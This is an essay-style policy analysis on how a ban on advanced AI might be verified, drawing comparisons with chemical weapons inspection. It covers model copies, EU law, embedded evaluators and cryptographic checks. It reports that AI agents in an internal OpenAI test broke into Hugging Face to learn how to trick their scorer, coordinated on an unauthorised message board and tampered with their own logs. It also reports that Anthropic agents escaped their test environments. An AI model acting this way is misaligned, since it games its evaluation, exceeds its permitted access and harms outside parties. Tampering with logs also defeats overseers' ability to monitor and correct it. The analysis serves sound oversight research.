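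Internal use of AI models matters more as companies apply them to AI research. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that, apart from one jump, its pace of progress had barely changed. Including recent models that the company uses internally raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

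### Copies and missing residue

Governments could require AI developers to declare their data centres, chips and plans for large training runs, much as the CWC requires declarations for chemicals. Inspectors would compare these declarations with electricity bills and chip purchases. This would probably work well for declared sites, but inspectors would have to depend on informants and intelligence for undeclared ones, as they did with the weapons Syria concealed.

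The comparison with chemical weapons fails for destruction. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system. An inspector can confirm that a bomb is destroyed by watching workers crush it, but watching someone delete a model doesn't rule out other copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a portable drive. The owner of a secret copy would still need many chips to run it at scale, so an inspector looking for banned models might do better to look for the computers.

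Training also leaves nothing like the traces of sarin that chemists can find in soil years later. A chip used to train a banned model last year looks the same as one that was not. The evidence is in the developer's records and the model itself, and the developer controls both.

### The break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was giving the agents a cybersecurity test. Because the test was internal, they ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its public products. A research prototype that OpenAI had never released led the break-in, alongside a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

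*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the timeline. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked it whether the attackers had reached OpenAI's data. An internal alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence against its own agents on 20 July, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

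The victim revealed the attack, and OpenAI, the company responsible, identified the source from its own records. Attribution took five days from the disclosure, far less than for most chemical attacks, but it depended on OpenAI being willing to check its records and disclose what it found. If the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, the public might never have heard about it. A duty to declare dangerous behaviour in testing would not have helped during the attack, because OpenAI did not know about the behaviour at the time.

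OpenAI then invited outsiders to investigate. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

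The investigators found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they could already produce. Many reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The finding shows the value of access, because the investigators could hardly have learned the agents' motive from Hugging Face's own records. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

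The investigation covered only the week that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine. OpenAI wrote its own account of the rest and did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge how much of the behaviour came from the models rather than the test.

The agents had also tampered with the logs of their own actions. Most schemes for checking AI rely on logs, and they are usually designed on the assumption that the company is the one with a motive to alter them. After July 2026, these schemes also need to keep the logs where the AI systems being logged can't alter them.

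The attack quickly became a political argument for a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the attack when he announced his bill. A failed test inside OpenAI that harmed no one outside the company would have been much less persuasive.

### Does EU law cover a model still in testing?

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of an AI model before the model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue this exemption puts tests like OpenAI's beyond the law's reach. By then, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Anthropic had disclosed that its agents had also got out of test environments and into other systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open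 formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

The lawyers' argument is strong for the research prototype, which no customer had used. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

The case for applying the law is stronger where a company already sells a powerful model. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that may come from development as well as sale or use. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market by late August, so the Commission could examine how OpenAI had tested it. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It is doubtful whether that helps, because OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face, and the rule seems to concern deliberate trials.

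If the lawyers are right, a company could keep its most dangerous model exempt from the Act by never selling it. The exemption spares ordinary research, including safety research, from paperwork, and lawmakers wrote it for laboratories whose mistakes would have no effect outside the laboratory.

### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes him calling this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started receiving such access. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it might help malicious users or competitors.

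METR's first large study of this kind, published on 5 November, drew on data about training, computing and internal models, and on interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. A ban on AI that builds better AI would need this kind of evidence, which satellites cannot provide.

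Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help a rival. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

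Access also let METR check a public claim against private records, as inspectors do with a chemical declaration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic's public report in August said AI had sped up research by a large amount, but less than twofold. In the confidential version, the company's central estimate was a factor of just under two. It thought the true figure was probably lower still, but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97.

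The difference is small, but a factor of two had become a dividing line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Gyges doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. Two months after this criticism, METR published findings less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own report, which is some evidence of independence. But Gyges's point about authority still stands. Syria could delay inspectors who had treaty rights by refusing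 one expert a visa, and METR has only an agreement with the company it is examining.

OpenAI announced in mid-November that it too would embed assessors, from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors may publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported on 3 December that six American companies were to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but minimum standards for internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027. The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has agreed what they should require. The accord is voluntary and does not bind developers in China.

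### Proposals for checking an agreement

A treaty between rival governments would need evidence of compliance that neither side had to take on trust. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate ways to get it. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, the others might still catch a violation. Baker and colleagues caution that engineers have not yet built or seriously tested many of the devices.

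Researchers have tested one way of checking a training run, though only on small language models such as GPT-2. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud propose that the developer save copies of the model at intervals during training, together with the data used between them. An inspector repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks whether the result matches the next saved copy. Models also tend to be unusually good at predicting text they have recently trained on, so the inspector can test whether the developer used the data it listed. This is perhaps the closest AI equivalent to the impurities that linked Syrian sarin to its maker.

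A perfect result would prove that the declared run was genuine, but it would not rule out a second, undeclared run. To do that, inspectors would have to add up all the computing the developer could have done and subtract what it had declared. UN inspectors tried a similar subtraction with Iraq's chemical bombs, and the calculation for AI would be just as sensitive to small errors. At 40 per cent of its peak speed, Horinger could perform about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in a month. If inspectors could account for 90 per cent of them, the remaining 10 per cent would still be enough for a training run above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

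A newer tool checks which model a company is running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype developed with academic cryptographers. A company using it first commits to a particular model with a cryptographic code, and can then produce a mathematical proof that this model wrote a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

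The main obstacle is cost, since Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts it at 70 to 95 times that of ordinary running. A company would not have to prove every answer, however. Suppose it gives a million answers and an inspector afterwards chooses 1,000 at random for proof. This adds less than 10 per cent to the total cost. If 1 per cent of the answers came from an undeclared model, the chance of missing all of them would be

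0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004.

If only one answer in a thousand came from the undeclared model, the chance of missing it would rise to about 37 per cent. If the company used that model only for its own research and left those answers out of the million, the inspector would have no chance of finding it. FlashProve can therefore show that a declared model is in use, but it cannot rule out a stronger one.

Analysts already estimate the size of data centres from satellite images, and evaluators have worked inside two leading companies. But no rival governments appear to have tried a complete verification system, in which each side would have to let the other's devices or inspectors near its most valuable computers.

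### Ban only what outsiders can see?

One position is that governments should ban only what they can check. A ban on secret methods or internal models would burden the companies that obey it and give an advantage to those that cheat. It could also produce false accusations, as when the United States and its allies took gaps in Iraq's weapons records as evidence that it still had the weapons. A rival's unexplained computing capacity could likewise be a sign of a banned training run or of poor bookkeeping. On this view, a sensible ban would cover very large data centres, advanced chips and released models.

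A ban on large computers would hold back medical research that needs them, and a developer with better methods could still build the dangerous system on a smaller one. A rule about released models also gives a company a reason to keep its best model unreleased, when outsiders know least about it.

The opposite position is that waiting for visible use would be too late. A thief could copy a dangerous model from a company's computers and spread it before any regulator had examined it. Those who fear superintelligence also think that people might not be able to regain control after its first visible misuse. That argument depends on how likely such a disaster is, and experts disagree widely. But the more modest claim that harm can come before release doesn't depend on superintelligence, and the July break-in at Hugging Face supports it, because an unreleased model did the damage during a test.

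A ban can also be useful before inspectors can detect every breach. Japanese police waited for another crime before they searched Aum's plant, partly because making sarin was legal. A law against training certain systems would let a court order a search at the first good evidence of a breach, and would give engineers a clear offence to report. Most outsiders learned of the Novichok programme from scientists who had worked on it. The threat of 20 years in prison could discourage engineers who took part before they had doubts from coming forward, unless the law protected those who did.

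The two positions are closer on computing power, which outsiders can check early enough to matter. Even supporters of a wider ban would need an accurate count of the chips, and the best time to count them is as they leave the few factories that can produce them. Once owners have resold the chips or spread them across many small sites, inspectors will have to reconstruct the total from old records.
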